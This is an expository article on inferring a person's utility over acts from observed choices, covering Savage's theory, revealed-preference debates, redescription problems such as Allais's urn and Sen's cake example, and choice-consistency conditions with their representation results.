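# Learning a person's utility over acts from the choices they make

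## Acts, preferences and choices

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, when they do not know everything that affects the result. Its central principle is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, traces the principle to Daniel Bernoulli and the eighteenth-century debates over the value of gambles. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey outlined how one might infer a person's beliefs and values from their preferences, and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage published the version best known today.

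Theories of utility over acts usually start with a person's complete ranking of the available options and derive a utility from it, a function that gives higher numbers to options higher in the ranking. An observer rarely has such a ranking, but can see individual choices, such as a shopper taking one brand from a shelf of six or a doctor prescribing one of three treatments. Researchers in economics, statistics and machine learning all study how to infer a utility from records of such choices. They use Savage's terms even where they don't make his assumptions.

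### States, outcomes and acts

Savage (1972), in a later edition of the 1954 book *Foundations of Statistics*, describes every decision in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state is one complete way the facts the person is unsure of might turn out. An outcome, which Savage calls a "consequence", is anything that may happen to the person, whether it concerns money, health or the approval of friends. An act is an option, which Savage treats as a function that assigns an outcome to each state, so two acts that lead to the same outcome in every state are the same act. In Savage's example, a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to look at it first, or throw it away.

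A shop clerk faces a decision with the same structure when a customer returns an item and asks for a refund. This example simplifies one in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), where the states combine the item's price, its condition and the customer's honesty, and each outcome pairs a cash flow with whether the shop has kept to its returns policy. Two states are enough here, defective and working. The clerk can refund at once, refuse, or inspect the item and then decide. The numbers are the clerk's utility over outcomes, also called her taste.

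| Act | Item defective | Item working |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | shop pays a valid claim at once: 6 | shop pays an invalid claim: 0 |
| Refuse | shop turns down a valid claim: −10 | shop turns down an invalid claim at once: 8 |
| Inspect | shop pays a valid claim after a delay: 4 | shop turns down an invalid claim after a check: 6 |

If an inspection could miss the fault, the clerk would not know what "inspect" leads to even if she knew the state. Savage faced the same problem in his omelet example, where it may be uncertain whether one rotten egg will spoil all six, and he solved it by splitting the states further. The clerk's table would then have four columns, one for each combination of the item's condition and the inspection's reliability. Inspecting also leads to another decision, but Savage counts a whole plan, such as "inspect, then refund if the item is defective and decline if it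 is not", as a single act.

Suppose the clerk gives probability 0.7 to the item being defective. Refunding is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2, refusing is worth 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 8 = −4.6, and inspecting is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6, so she inspects. Then she hears of several complaints about the same batch, and her probability of a defect rises to 0.9. Refunding is now worth 5.4, inspecting 4.2 and refusing −8.2, so she refunds without inspecting, although her utilities have not changed. With these utilities, she refuses if her probability of a defect is below 1/8, inspects if it is between 1/8 and 3/4, and refunds if it is higher. Bradley's example of a traveller late for an appointment has the same structure. The traveller prefers the bus to walking at even odds of heavy traffic, but prefers walking when the probability of a jam is high enough, while minding being late just as much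 in both cases.

### What Savage assumes and what he proves

These calculations start with a person's probabilities and tastes and derive the choice from them. Savage's theorem instead starts with only a ranking of acts and shows that, if the ranking meets certain postulates, there are probabilities and utilities that generate it.

Savage's first postulate is that the ranking is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two acts, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she ranks inspecting at least as high as refunding, and refunding at least as high as refusing, she ranks inspecting at least as high as refusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the rest. Under the sure-thing principle, the person ignores any state in which two acts have the same outcome. For example, if refunding and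 inspecting had the same outcome for a working item, only the defective case should determine which she prefers. Another postulate requires her to rank outcomes the same way whatever she learns about the state. Another requires that if she would rather bet on the item being defective than on rain tomorrow, she still would if the prize changed. Savage also assumes that she is not indifferent between all acts and that states can be divided very finely. However bad an outcome is, there must be some event so improbable that adding the bad outcome there would not reverse a preference she already has. Repeated coin tosses supply such events. A seventh postulate extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

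From these Savage derives a probability p for the states and a utility u for the outcomes such that the person ranks acts by

v(x) = Σ p(s) u(x(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, and x(s) is the outcome of act x in state s. The proof gets beliefs out of bets. If the clerk would rather win a prize when the item is defective than when it is working, Savage takes that to mean that she thinks a defect more probable. The fine division of states turns such comparisons into numbers. Once he has numerical probabilities, Savage can treat acts as lotteries and use the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved for lotteries in 1944. The probabilities are unique, and so is u, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, though the uniqueness of the probabilities holds only on the assumption that the utility of an outcome does not change with the state in which it arrives.

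Savage requires the ranking to include an act for every way of assigning outcomes to states, which is far more than the options anyone really has. The clerk has three acts, which make three pairs to compare. Her table contains six outcomes and two states, so the ranking must cover 36 acts and 630 pairs, and the coin tosses add more. Some of the 36 acts make no sense. In one, the shop pays a valid claim in the state where the item works, although the claim is invalid in that state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it is hard to see how a rational person could form preferences over such acts, or why she should, but without them the ranking is not rich enough for the theorem.

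### Choices as the data

Savage treated preference as a disposition to choose rather than a feeling. Loosely, a person prefers one act to another if they would pick it if only those two were available. He found it "especially objectionable" to determine preferences by asking people to introspect. His theory is in that sense already about choice, but the choices are hypothetical, and he takes as given a choice for every pair of acts. He mainly used the postulates to "police" his own decisions for consistency, and he called the theory crude and shallow as a prediction of how people behave.

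Most philosophers read preference differently, as a judgement that explains a choice. Completeness holds automatically if preferring is just choosing, because the clerk has a customer in front of her and must do something. It can fail on the judgement reading, since she may have no view on which of two acts is better, and her choice will not show that she lacks one.

Benavoli and colleagues, who are interested in machine assistants that must learn what a person wants, replace Savage's ranking of acts with choices. They describe a decision problem by its states, outcomes, acts and choice function. A choice function C takes any menu A, meaning a set of acts on offer, and returns the subset C(A) that the person would accept. She rejects the rest. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, a 2024 text on the same approach, also assumes that C(A) is never empty,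 so the person accepts at least one act from every menu.

The observer's data are then a list of menus, each with the acts the person accepted from it. Suppose the clerk's probability of a defect stays at 0.7. When offered all three acts, she inspects, which shows that she ranks inspecting above the other two but doesn't show how she ranks refunding against refusing. When the inspection desk is closed, she can only refund or refuse, and she refunds. The observer can now infer the order inspect, refund, refuse, and can predict that she would inspect if offered only refusing and inspecting. Savage takes such an order as given, whereas the observer infers it from two choices, assuming that the clerk chooses consistently from one menu to the next.

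It also depends on her beliefs staying the same. An observer who had not heard about the faulty batch would see the same clerk with the same menu inspect on Monday and refund on Friday. Benavoli and colleagues suggest recording what the person already knows, such as the price of the item and the customer's history of claims, as context for the choice. They learn v, the utility over acts, directly, without splitting it into probabilities and taste or assuming that taste is the same in every state. If the clerk's choices satisfy Savage's postulates, one can still write v as his weighted sum on a suitable scale, but v can order her acts even if her choices violate the postulates.

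An observer can learn how a person ranks many acts without offering her many separate menus. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* describes a method that Savage credits to W. Allen Wallis. The observer asks the person to rank a list of options, draws two of them at random, and gives her whichever she ranked higher. Since any pair may be drawn, she has a reason to rank the options in each pair as she would choose between them.

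### When a person accepts more than one act

A shopper on a website may click on several products, so C(A) can contain more than one act. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* describes two ways to interpret this. On the traditional reading, every accepted act is at least as good as everything else on the menu, so the person is indifferent between the acts she accepts. On the more general reading, no act on the menu is better than an accepted one (the accepted acts are undominated), but two accepted acts may be incomparable, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good.

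If the clerk's probability of a defect is exactly 3/4, refunding and inspecting are each worth 4.5, and she is indifferent between them. Suppose instead that she cannot decide between 0.7 and 0.9. Inspecting is best at 0.7, refunding is best at 0.9, and refusing is worst at both. She rejects refusing and accepts the other two, so C(A) is the same set as before. *Choice functions based on sets of strict partial orders* (2020) covers the general case, in which a person, or a group whose members disagree, has several orderings of the acts and accepts any act ranked top in at least one of them.

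Savage's test for indifference separates the two cases. The test is to add a small bonus to one act in every state and see whether the choice changes. If 0.1 is added to each outcome of refunding, the clerk at 3/4 accepts only refunding. The clerk who is torn between 0.7 and 0.9 still accepts both acts, because at 0.7 inspecting still beats refunding by 4.6 to 4.3. Savage was not fully satisfied with the test, because whoever runs it must already know what counts as a small bonus to the person being tested. He thought about allowing incomparable acts but guessed that the idea would prove "a blind alley".

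*Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) takes a choice set with several members to mean only that the person rejects the other acts and that the model lacks the information to choose among those that remain. This is a weaker claim than saying the person finds the remaining acts incomparable, because the person may have a preference among them that the model doesn't capture. De Bock and De Cooman (2019), in *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability*, start from the choice sets themselves, whatever decision rule may have produced them.

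### Ordinal and cardinal utility

An ordinal utility represents only the order in which a person ranks acts. When the probability of a defect is 0.7, the clerk's acts of inspecting, refunding and refusing have the values 4.6, 4.2 and −4.6, but 3, 2 and 1 would do equally well because they give the same order. For a finite set of acts, an ordinal utility exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive.

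A cardinal utility gives the relative size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. As with temperature, we can choose the zero and the unit, and everything else is then fixed. Doubling all the clerk's outcome utilities and adding 3 would not change any of her choices. A change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can change what she does. For example, if the utility of paying a valid claim after a delay drops from 4 to 2, the six outcomes stay in the same order, but the expected utility of inspecting falls from 4.6 to 3.2, and the clerk refunds instead. Expected utility therefore requires a cardinal taste.

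Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the gaps between utilities. The clerk's best outcome has utility 8 and her worst −10, so the delayed payment, with utility 4, is 14/18, or 7/9, of the way from worst to best. She should therefore be indifferent between the delayed payment for certain and a lottery with a 7/9 chance of the best outcome and a 2/9 chance of the worst. If the delayed payment had utility 2, the matching chance of the best outcome would be 2/3. The scale applies only to her, so her utility of 6 can't be compared with a colleague's 6.

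Savage obtains a cardinal u from preferences alone because his enormous set of acts includes bets that serve as such lotteries. The utility over acts that an observer infers from choices is ordinal unless she assumes something more. Benavoli and colleagues note that a learner can recover it only up to a change that preserves the order. From the clerk's two menus, the observer learns that the clerk prefers inspecting to refunding, but not by how much.

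## Describing the options a person chose between

The observer of the shop clerk started with a complete table of acts, states and outcomes, but someone who watches a stranger take an apple sees only her hand move. To record a menu A and the accepted acts C(A), this observer has to decide what else was on offer, what the stranger thought might happen, and what she ended up with.

*Objects of revealed preference* (Schwarz 2019) points out that several records of a choice can fit the same movement. Suppose a banana lay to the right of the apple. The stranger may prefer having an apple to having a banana, she may have wanted to leave the banana for someone else, or she may always take the thing on the left. These records lead to different predictions. If the fruits swap places, someone who prefers apples takes the apple again, while someone who always takes the thing on the left takes the banana.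 If the stranger never noticed the banana, she did not choose the apple over it.

Inferring utilities from choices requires options that appear on more than one menu. The observer could rank the clerk's three acts only because refunding and refusing appeared on both of her menus. An option described in full detail, such as an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris with a banana to its right, never appears on a second menu. Economists usually describe options much more coarsely, assuming that people care only about which goods they get. Schwarz objects that people care about many other things, so utilities inferred this way often misrepresent what they value. He knows of no good general solution.

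### Samuelson and the argument from belief

The attempt to work from choices alone began with a 1938 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts that Samuelson wanted to rid economics of utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure. The standard theory started from each consumer's ranking of goods and derived restrictions on how her purchases change with prices. Samuelson tried to derive the same restrictions from conditions on observable choices. He obtained most of them, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker obtained the rest with a stronger condition, so the two theories had the same implications for demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility from a finite record of purchases.

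Many economists also drew the philosophical conclusion that preferring X to Y is nothing more than choosing X when Y is available. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2015) call this kind of view behaviourism. They defend mentalism, which treats preferences and beliefs as real things that, like electrons, we can't observe directly.

The main argument against behaviourism about preference, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman has pressed for many years, turns on belief. With an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, it runs as follows:

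1. If preferring is nothing more than choosing, then a full record of a person's choices is enough to settle what she prefers.
2. What a person chooses depends on what she believes about the options as well as on what she prefers. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream.
3. So different preferences can lead to the same choice. Someone who loves wasabi, and knows what is on the spoon, eats it too.
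4. A record of choices therefore does not settle what a person prefers, and preferring is not the same as choosing.

A behaviourist can reply that Sam and the wasabi lover do not make all the same choices, because Sam leaves the bowl alone if someone labels it. On this view, beliefs are part of the circumstances of a choice, and to prefer falafel to kebab is to choose the falafel when one believes it is falafel. Francesco Guala has objected that this brings back the psychology behaviourists wanted to do without. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Hausman thinks its defenders mistook the fair concern that economics should be testable for a ban on mentioning unobservable states of mind.

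Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know something about beliefs, but only to describe the options. She requires the description to be consistent with what the person believes about her actions and their consequences, and to include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the person's choice. Elsewhere she gives the example of a woman who drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to keep calm. The woman's options are then "coffee before a meeting", "coffee on a free day" and so on. Thoma holds that an economist who has described the options this way can again treat preferences as patterns of choice, and need not say what motivates the woman.

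Beck replies that the meeting changes the woman's choice because she cares about being calm, so an economist who follows Thoma's rule is using information about motives without calling it that. That seems right about why the rule works, but it is less of a problem for an observer, who can apply the rule without a theory of motives by seeing what the woman drinks with and without a meeting. The observer still has to think of meetings as something that might matter. Beck imagines an observer who sees the woman only on days without meetings and gives coffee a higher utility than tea. This utility rationalises every choice so far but wrongly predicts that she will choose coffee on the day of her next meeting.

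A separate objection to behaviourism is that a choice cannot explain itself. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers it with a different account of explanation. This dispute matters less to someone who only wants to predict the next choice.

### The wax apple

Schwarz doubts that either Hausman or Thoma has described the problem with beliefs correctly. Suppose a man knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but is wrong about which is which, and picks up the petrol. If we list his options as "a cup of water" and "a cup of petrol", the list agrees with what he believes is on offer, yet it would be absurd to infer that he prefers petrol. Thoma could answer that the man also has a belief about the particular cup in his hand, and that the description should match it. That answer doesn't help with Schwarz's other case, in which a person only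 suspects that an apple is made of wax. Her choice depends on how strongly she suspects it and how much she would mind if it were wax.

Savage's acts can represent her suspicion. With some made-up utilities, her table might be:

| Act | The thing is an apple | The thing is wax |
|---|---|---|
| Take the thing that looks like an apple | a real apple: 10 | a wax apple: 0 |
| Take the banana | a banana: 6 | a banana: 6 |

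She likes apples better, but she takes the banana whenever her probability that the apple is real is below 0.6. An observer who knows the apple is real, and so leaves out the column for wax, will conclude that she prefers bananas. So the function from states to outcomes that represents an act depends on which states the chooser considers possible, and these may differ from the states the observer considers possible.

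The label of the top row must also be neutral between the states. If the observer called the act "taking an apple", it could not lead to a wax apple, and the right-hand column would make no sense. In Schwarz's procedure, the observer therefore first finds a neutral description of what the person can do, such as "take the thing that looks like an apple", and then works out what it leads to in each state. This also explains why some functions are not options. For example, one function gives her an apple if the thing is an apple and a banana if it is wax. This function is well defined, but no neutral description of reaching for either item leads to those outcomes.

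The observer ranks functions rather than neutral descriptions because "take the thing on the left" would move up and down the ranking as the fruits changed places, even if the person's tastes stayed fixed. The two steps also settle a difficulty about what states are. The philosopher David Lewis took a state to be a full account of how the things a person cares about depend on what she does. That makes a state a function from acts to outcomes, so it would be circular to define those acts as functions from states to outcomes. Schwarz avoids this problem by using the neutral descriptions as the acts in Lewis's definition and Savage's functions as the things the person ranks.

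Schwarz admits that there is not always a neutral description. Someone may assign a small probability to her arm having just become paralysed, and in that state she cannot take the thing that looks like an apple. The observer could write "try to take" instead, but Schwarz suspects that there will always be a further state in which she cannot even try.

### When the menu changes the choice

Even without any uncertainty, whether a person's choices look consistent can depend on how the options are described. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss two examples by the economist Amartya Sen. In one, a guest who chooses first from a plate of cake takes the medium piece when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small piece when offered only the small and the medium. A guest who takes an apple from a bowl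 of two but declines the last apple in a bowl behaves similarly. In Sen's other example, a woman would rather go to an acquaintance's home for tea than stay away, but she stays away when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

No utility over the pieces of cake rationalises the guest's choices, because her choice from one menu requires the medium piece to have a higher utility than the small one, and her choice from the other requires the reverse. Her choices violate the contraction property, which requires that an act accepted from a menu is still accepted from any smaller menu that contains it. Yet neither woman seems irrational. The guest is polite and never takes the largest piece. The other woman has learned something about her acquaintance, much as the clerk learned about the faulty batch, except that she learned it from the menu itself.

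The observer can restore consistency by describing the options differently. One way is to record what each piece leaves for the next person. The guest then chooses between "small for me, medium for the other" and "medium for me, small for the other" on one occasion, and among three different options on the other. The menus no longer share an option, so the contraction property holds vacuously. Another way is to record only the rank of each piece. This seems better, although Baccelli and Mongin treat it as equally empty. Both options on the menu of two, "largest" and "second-largest", are now also on the menu of three, and the guest takes the second-largest each time, so the property holds, and not vacuously. The observer can also predict from this description that she will take the second-largest of four pieces.

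An observer who can redescribe options freely can rationalise any choices. Suppose the observer writes the whole menu into every option, as in "the medium piece, taken from a plate with a small and a medium piece". Each option then belongs to exactly one menu, so the observer can give utility 1 to whatever the person accepted and 0 to whatever she rejected. This method rationalises every possible choice function but predicts nothing about any new menu. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints on redescription "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

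He was writing about a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais had posed in 1953. One version uses an urn with 100 numbered balls and prizes in millions of francs:

| Act | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, first menu | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky, first menu | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Safe, second menu | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Risky, second menu | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose the safe act from the first menu and the risky act from the second. Within each menu, the two acts give the same prize on balls 12 to 100. The menus are identical on the other balls, so Savage's sure-thing principle requires the same choice from both. Some philosophers answer that getting nothing on ball 11 is worse in the first menu, where it comes with regret at having passed up a guaranteed 100 million. If "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing",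 the principle no longer applies. Baccelli and Mongin find this answer incomplete because someone who took the safe act should also feel regret if one of balls 1 to 10 comes up. Once the observer includes that regret, the conclusion depends on how the regrets compare.

John Broome proposed limiting such moves by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness and regret may pass this test, but the day of the week usually won't. James Dreier objected that attributing an unusual preference to someone might make her choices consistent even if she doesn't have that preference and simply made a mistake. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* (2008) gives an example in which a person accepts a lower payoff in order to bet that the next coin flip will differ from recent ones. It is far more plausible that she thinks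 the other side is "due" than that she prefers winning on a change of side, though either would explain her choice.

A rival rule, which the philosopher Lara Buchak drew from Dreier's work, separates two outcomes only if this person has a preference between them. Dreier proposed asking the person, which may work in the cake example but is unlikely to work for Allais's urn. Baccelli and Mongin on balance prefer this rule to Broome's, but would use Broome's where asking is impractical. An observer who sees only choices cannot apply the rule directly, because she is still trying to infer the person's preferences. She can still vary one feature at a time, as with the coffee drinker. If the guest takes the largest piece when nobody is waiting for the rest, the observer has reason to include the next person in the description.

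Baccelli and Mongin also want a redescription to be part of a general theory. For the cake example, they consider a 2009 model by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, which adds a list of the options that a norm forbids on each menu. They find that the contraction property, adapted to this model, still holds only vacuously, because politeness forbids the medium piece when it is the larger of two. Schwarz, in a 2022 response, suggests keeping the ordinary expected-utility rule and constraining the utility function instead, for instance by requiring that regret always grow with the size of the prize missed. Such a constraint would allow the redescribed theory to make predictions.

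### Building the states from the choices

So far the observer has supplied the states and outcomes. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) say that for many complex decisions they think it is ridiculous to assume that there is a natural set of states and that people could describe it. They start instead with options described in ordinary words. An option is either a basic action, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", or a small program of the form "if this is true, do a, otherwise do b", where a and b can also be programs. They call the statement after "if" a test.

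In the fruit example, the basic actions are "take left" and "take right", and the test is "the left item is real". These give four different programs: take left, take right, take left if the left item is real and otherwise right, and take right if the left item is real and otherwise left. The third program gives the person an apple if the left item is an apple and a banana if it is wax, which is the function that Schwarz said was not an option. It becomes an option if the person can pinch the fruit before deciding, instead of having to choose by sight.

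The states are then the possible combinations of answers to the tests. With n tests there are at most 2ⁿ states, fewer if the person's view of the world rules some out. Blume and colleagues require her preferences over programs to satisfy a cancellation condition. Suppose two lists of programs give the same actions in every state, apart from their order. If she ranks each program in the first list, except the last, at least as high as its counterpart in the second, then she must rank the last program in the second list at least as high as the last program in the first. For example, if she ranks "left if real, otherwise right" at least as high as "take left", she must rank "take right" at least as high as "right if real, otherwise left". In both comparisons, the programs differ only in what she takes when the left item is wax.

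They prove that preferences satisfy this condition exactly when there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities under which she ranks programs by expected utility. If she can compare every pair of programs, one probability distribution and one utility function are enough. If she can't, the representation needs a set of them, and she prefers one program to another only when it has higher expected utility under every member of the set. If the representation uses a single utility function, the states may also have to include the different ways she might complete her ranking, as if she were unsure of her own preferences.

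Because the states reflect the person's own understanding, the approach can make sense of choices that change with the wording. In a 1982 experiment, McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 surgery patients, 90 live through the operation and the period after it, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. Others read that 10, 32 and 66 have died by those times. The figures for radiation were presented in the same two ways. Among people given survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those given mortality figures. The experimenter sees one decision described in two ways, but Blume and colleagues allow for a person who has not connected "90 live" with "10 die". Her states include some in which only one of those statements is true. Her preferences can then be consistent with her own understanding,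 although the observer has to accept states that are logically impossible.

This freedom can leave the person's probabilities undetermined. Suppose someone wants a table decoration and likes the left item better than the right whether or not it is wax. She ranks "take left" first, then "left if real, otherwise right", then "right if real, otherwise left", and "take right" last. Any probability above 1/2 that the item is real fits this ranking. The observer can also choose the outcomes. In their proof, Blume and colleagues start with utilities that may vary with the state and then relabel the outcomes so that the variation disappears. They concede that dividing preferences into beliefs and desires makes sense only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes. As with the cake, if the observer can write the outcomes freely, a person too easily counts as maximising expected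 utility.

### Acts that nobody could choose

Savage avoids this looseness by having the person rank far more acts than anyone could really offer her. The most important are constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Savage uses them to define preferences between outcomes. A person prefers one outcome to another if she prefers the constant act that gives the first to the constant act that gives the second.

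Some constant acts are ordinary options, such as the banana in the table. Others are impossible, such as the act on which the clerk's shop pays a valid claim whether or not the item works. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, notes that outcomes usually specify everything the person cares about, and that Savage's functions are meant to represent acts she might perform. It is hard to satisfy both conditions, because the more circumstances the observer includes in an outcome, the fewer states it can occur in. If "nothing, with regret at missing a certain 100 million" is an outcome in Allais's problem, Savage's theory requires an act that leaves the person with that outcome whichever ball is drawn. Redescribing outcomes to save one of his postulates therefore makes his set of acts less plausible.

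No observer can actually offer someone such an act. She could ask the person to imagine it, but if preferring is a disposition to choose, it is unclear what the person's answer would be about. Money is the easiest case, because an observer can offer a payment of $100 whatever happens. Blume and colleagues have a version of their theory for insurance and financial assets in which the outcomes are given in advance and also count as basic actions. In this version, they assume that the person ranks the outcomes in the same way whichever tests come out true.

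Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, reverses Savage's approach by deriving preferences from probabilities and utilities. His ranking also covers many unavailable acts, but he does not need them as evidence. He contrasts this with the approach of Martin Peterson, who considers only acts that could be available and asks only which of them are best. An observer can't see a person's probabilities and utilities, so she can't start from them, but she can follow Peterson in considering only real options. Benavoli and colleagues do this when they encode each act as a list of numbers and learn a utility over acts from the menus people face. They can predict what the clerk will do without asking how she ranks paying a valid claim on a working item. But they give up Savage's guarantee that only one probability and one taste fit her preferences.

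## When choices can be summarised by a utility

An observer who considers only real options has little more to work with than the person's choice function, C. Some choice functions come from a single utility over acts, meaning that the person always accepts whatever has the highest value on the menu. Others don't, such as the polite guest's choices among pieces of cake. Since the 1950s, economists and mathematicians have looked for conditions on C that an observer can use to work out whether the choices can be summarised by one utility, by several, or by no set of utilities at all. The answers are simplest when there are finitely many acts and the observer knows what the person would accept from every menu.

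### Consistency between menus

In the table below, A ∪ B is the menu that combines A and B, A ∩ B contains the acts they share, and B ⊆ A means that A contains every act in B. The Greek letters follow Amartya Sen's notation.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff (α) | If she accepts an act from a menu, she accepts it from any smaller menu that contains it | If B ⊆ A, then C(A) ∩ B ⊆ C(B) |
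| Expansion (γ) | If she accepts an act from each of two menus, she accepts it from the two combined | C(A) ∩ C(B) ⊆ C(A ∪ B) |
| Aizerman | Removing acts she rejects never makes another rejected act acceptable | If C(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A, then C(B) ⊆ C(A) |
| β | If she accepts two acts from a menu, then from a larger menu she accepts both or neither | If B ⊆ A, x and y are in C(B), and x is in C(A), then y is in C(A) |
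| Path independence | Narrowing down part of the menu first does not change the result | C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ B) |

The guest violates the contraction property called Chernoff. *A Hyper-Relation Characterization of Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability* (Stewart, 2020) quotes the economist Klaus Nehring, who called it "the mother of all choice consistency conditions". Charles Plott proposed path independence in 1973, and Benavoli and colleagues treat it as the usual minimum for a rational chooser.

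Three acts are enough to break any of these conditions. Each row below lists what a different person accepts from each menu.

| Condition broken | {x, y} | {x, z} | {y, z} | {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoff | x | x, z | y, z | x, y, z |
| Expansion | x, y | x, z | y, z | x, y |
| Aizerman | x | x, z | y | x |
| β | x, y | x, z | z | x, z |
| Path independence | x | z | y | x, y, z |

The person in the Chernoff row might be a shopper who compares two products carefully but accepts any product when there are three. She accepts y from the full menu but rejects it from {x, y}. In the Expansion row, the person accepts z from {x, z} and from {y, z}, but rejects it from the full menu.

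The example in the Aizerman row is Stewart's. A buyer might prefer a new laptop (x) to last year's model (y), and last year's model to a tablet (z), but be unable to decide between the new laptop and the tablet. When all three are for sale, she accepts only the new laptop. If the shop withdraws last year's model, which she had rejected, the tablet becomes acceptable too.

The shop clerk who is torn between two probabilities of a defect is the example in the β row. Let x be inspecting, y refunding, and z refunding with Savage's small bonus added. She accepts both x and y when they are the only options. Once z is available, she rejects y because z is better than y in every state, but she still accepts x.

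In the last row, the person prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If she first narrows {x, y} down to x and then considers z, she ends with z. If she starts with {y, z}, she ends with x. Neither result matches what she accepts from the full menu.

The Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman rows each break only one of those three conditions, so none follows from the other two. The β row satisfies all three.

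### One utility

A person's choices can be summarised by a single complete and transitive ranking exactly when they satisfy Chernoff and β. To see why these conditions are sufficient, suppose the observer ranks x at least as high as y whenever the person accepts x from {x, y}. This ranking is complete because she always accepts something from each pair.

To check that the ranking is transitive, suppose the observer ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. The person must accept something from {x, y, z}. If she accepts z, then by Chernoff she also accepts z from {y, z}. She accepts y from that menu too, so by β she accepts y from all three. By the same argument, if she accepts y from all three, she also accepts x. So she always accepts x from the full menu, and by Chernoff she accepts it from {x, z}. A similar argument shows that she accepts exactly the highest-ranked acts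 in any menu.

If there are finitely many acts, the observer can turn the ranking into a utility by assigning each act the number of acts ranked equal to or below it, including itself.

Weaker conditions on choices guarantee only a weaker kind of ranking. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) credits Sen with the result that Chernoff and Expansion hold exactly when the choices come from an acyclic ranking, in which no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start. The laptop buyer has such a ranking, but no utility fits her choices. A utility would have to rank the new laptop above last year's model and last year's model above the tablet. She would then reject the tablet when offered only the tablet and the new laptop, which she does not do.

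### Several utilities

When no single utility fits, the observer can try to explain the choices with several, using one of two main rules. Under the undominated rule, the person rejects an act only if some other act on the menu is higher on every utility. Under the best-on-one rule, she accepts an act only if it is the best on the menu on at least one utility.

Suppose someone looking for a flat has one utility for quiet and another for being near work. Flat a scores (3, 0), flat b scores (0, 3) and flat c scores (1, 1). No flat is higher than another on both utilities, so under the undominated rule she accepts everything from every menu. Under the best-on-one rule she accepts only a and b from the full menu, since a is the quietest and b is the nearest. But she accepts c from {a, c} because it is nearer than a, and from {b, c} because it is quieter than b. These are the choices in the Expansion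 row.

The best-on-one rule ignores how good a compromise is. If c scored (2, 2), its average would be higher than a's or b's, but she would still drop it from the full menu. She would keep it only if the average counted as a third utility.

Moulin (1985), in *Choice functions over a finite set*, gave a unified account of when each rule can reproduce a person's choices. Under the undominated rule, some set of utilities reproduces them exactly when C satisfies Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman. Under the best-on-one rule, some set of utilities reproduces them exactly when C satisfies Chernoff and Aizerman. Moulin wrote that "None of the main results is original". *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* credits the best-on-one result to Mark Aizerman and Andrey Malishevski, who announced it before anyone published a proof.

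The undominated rule satisfies all three conditions. It satisfies Chernoff because removing acts from a menu can't make an accepted act dominated. It satisfies Expansion because if nothing in A and nothing in B dominates an act, nothing in the combined menu does. It satisfies Aizerman because, among finitely many acts, each rejected act is dominated by some accepted act, so it stays rejected when other rejected acts are removed. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) includes a proof that the rule is also path independent, so a person can discard dominated acts in stages without changing the result.

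In the other direction, the observer has to build the utilities from the choices. We say x beats y if the person accepts only x from {x, y}.

1. The pairs settle everything. By Chernoff, an act accepted from a menu is accepted from every pair within it, so nothing on the menu beats it. If nothing on the menu beats an act, the person accepts it from each of those pairs, and by Expansion she accepts it from the whole menu.
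2. Beating is transitive. If x beats y and y beats z, she accepts only x from {x, y, z}. Removing y then leaves z rejected, by Aizerman, so x beats z.
3. Several complete rankings can stand in for this partial one. In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that any such partial ranking can be completed, and for two acts that don't beat each other, either can be put on top. If the observer takes both completions for every such pair, x is above y in all of them exactly when x beats y. Each completion gives one utility.

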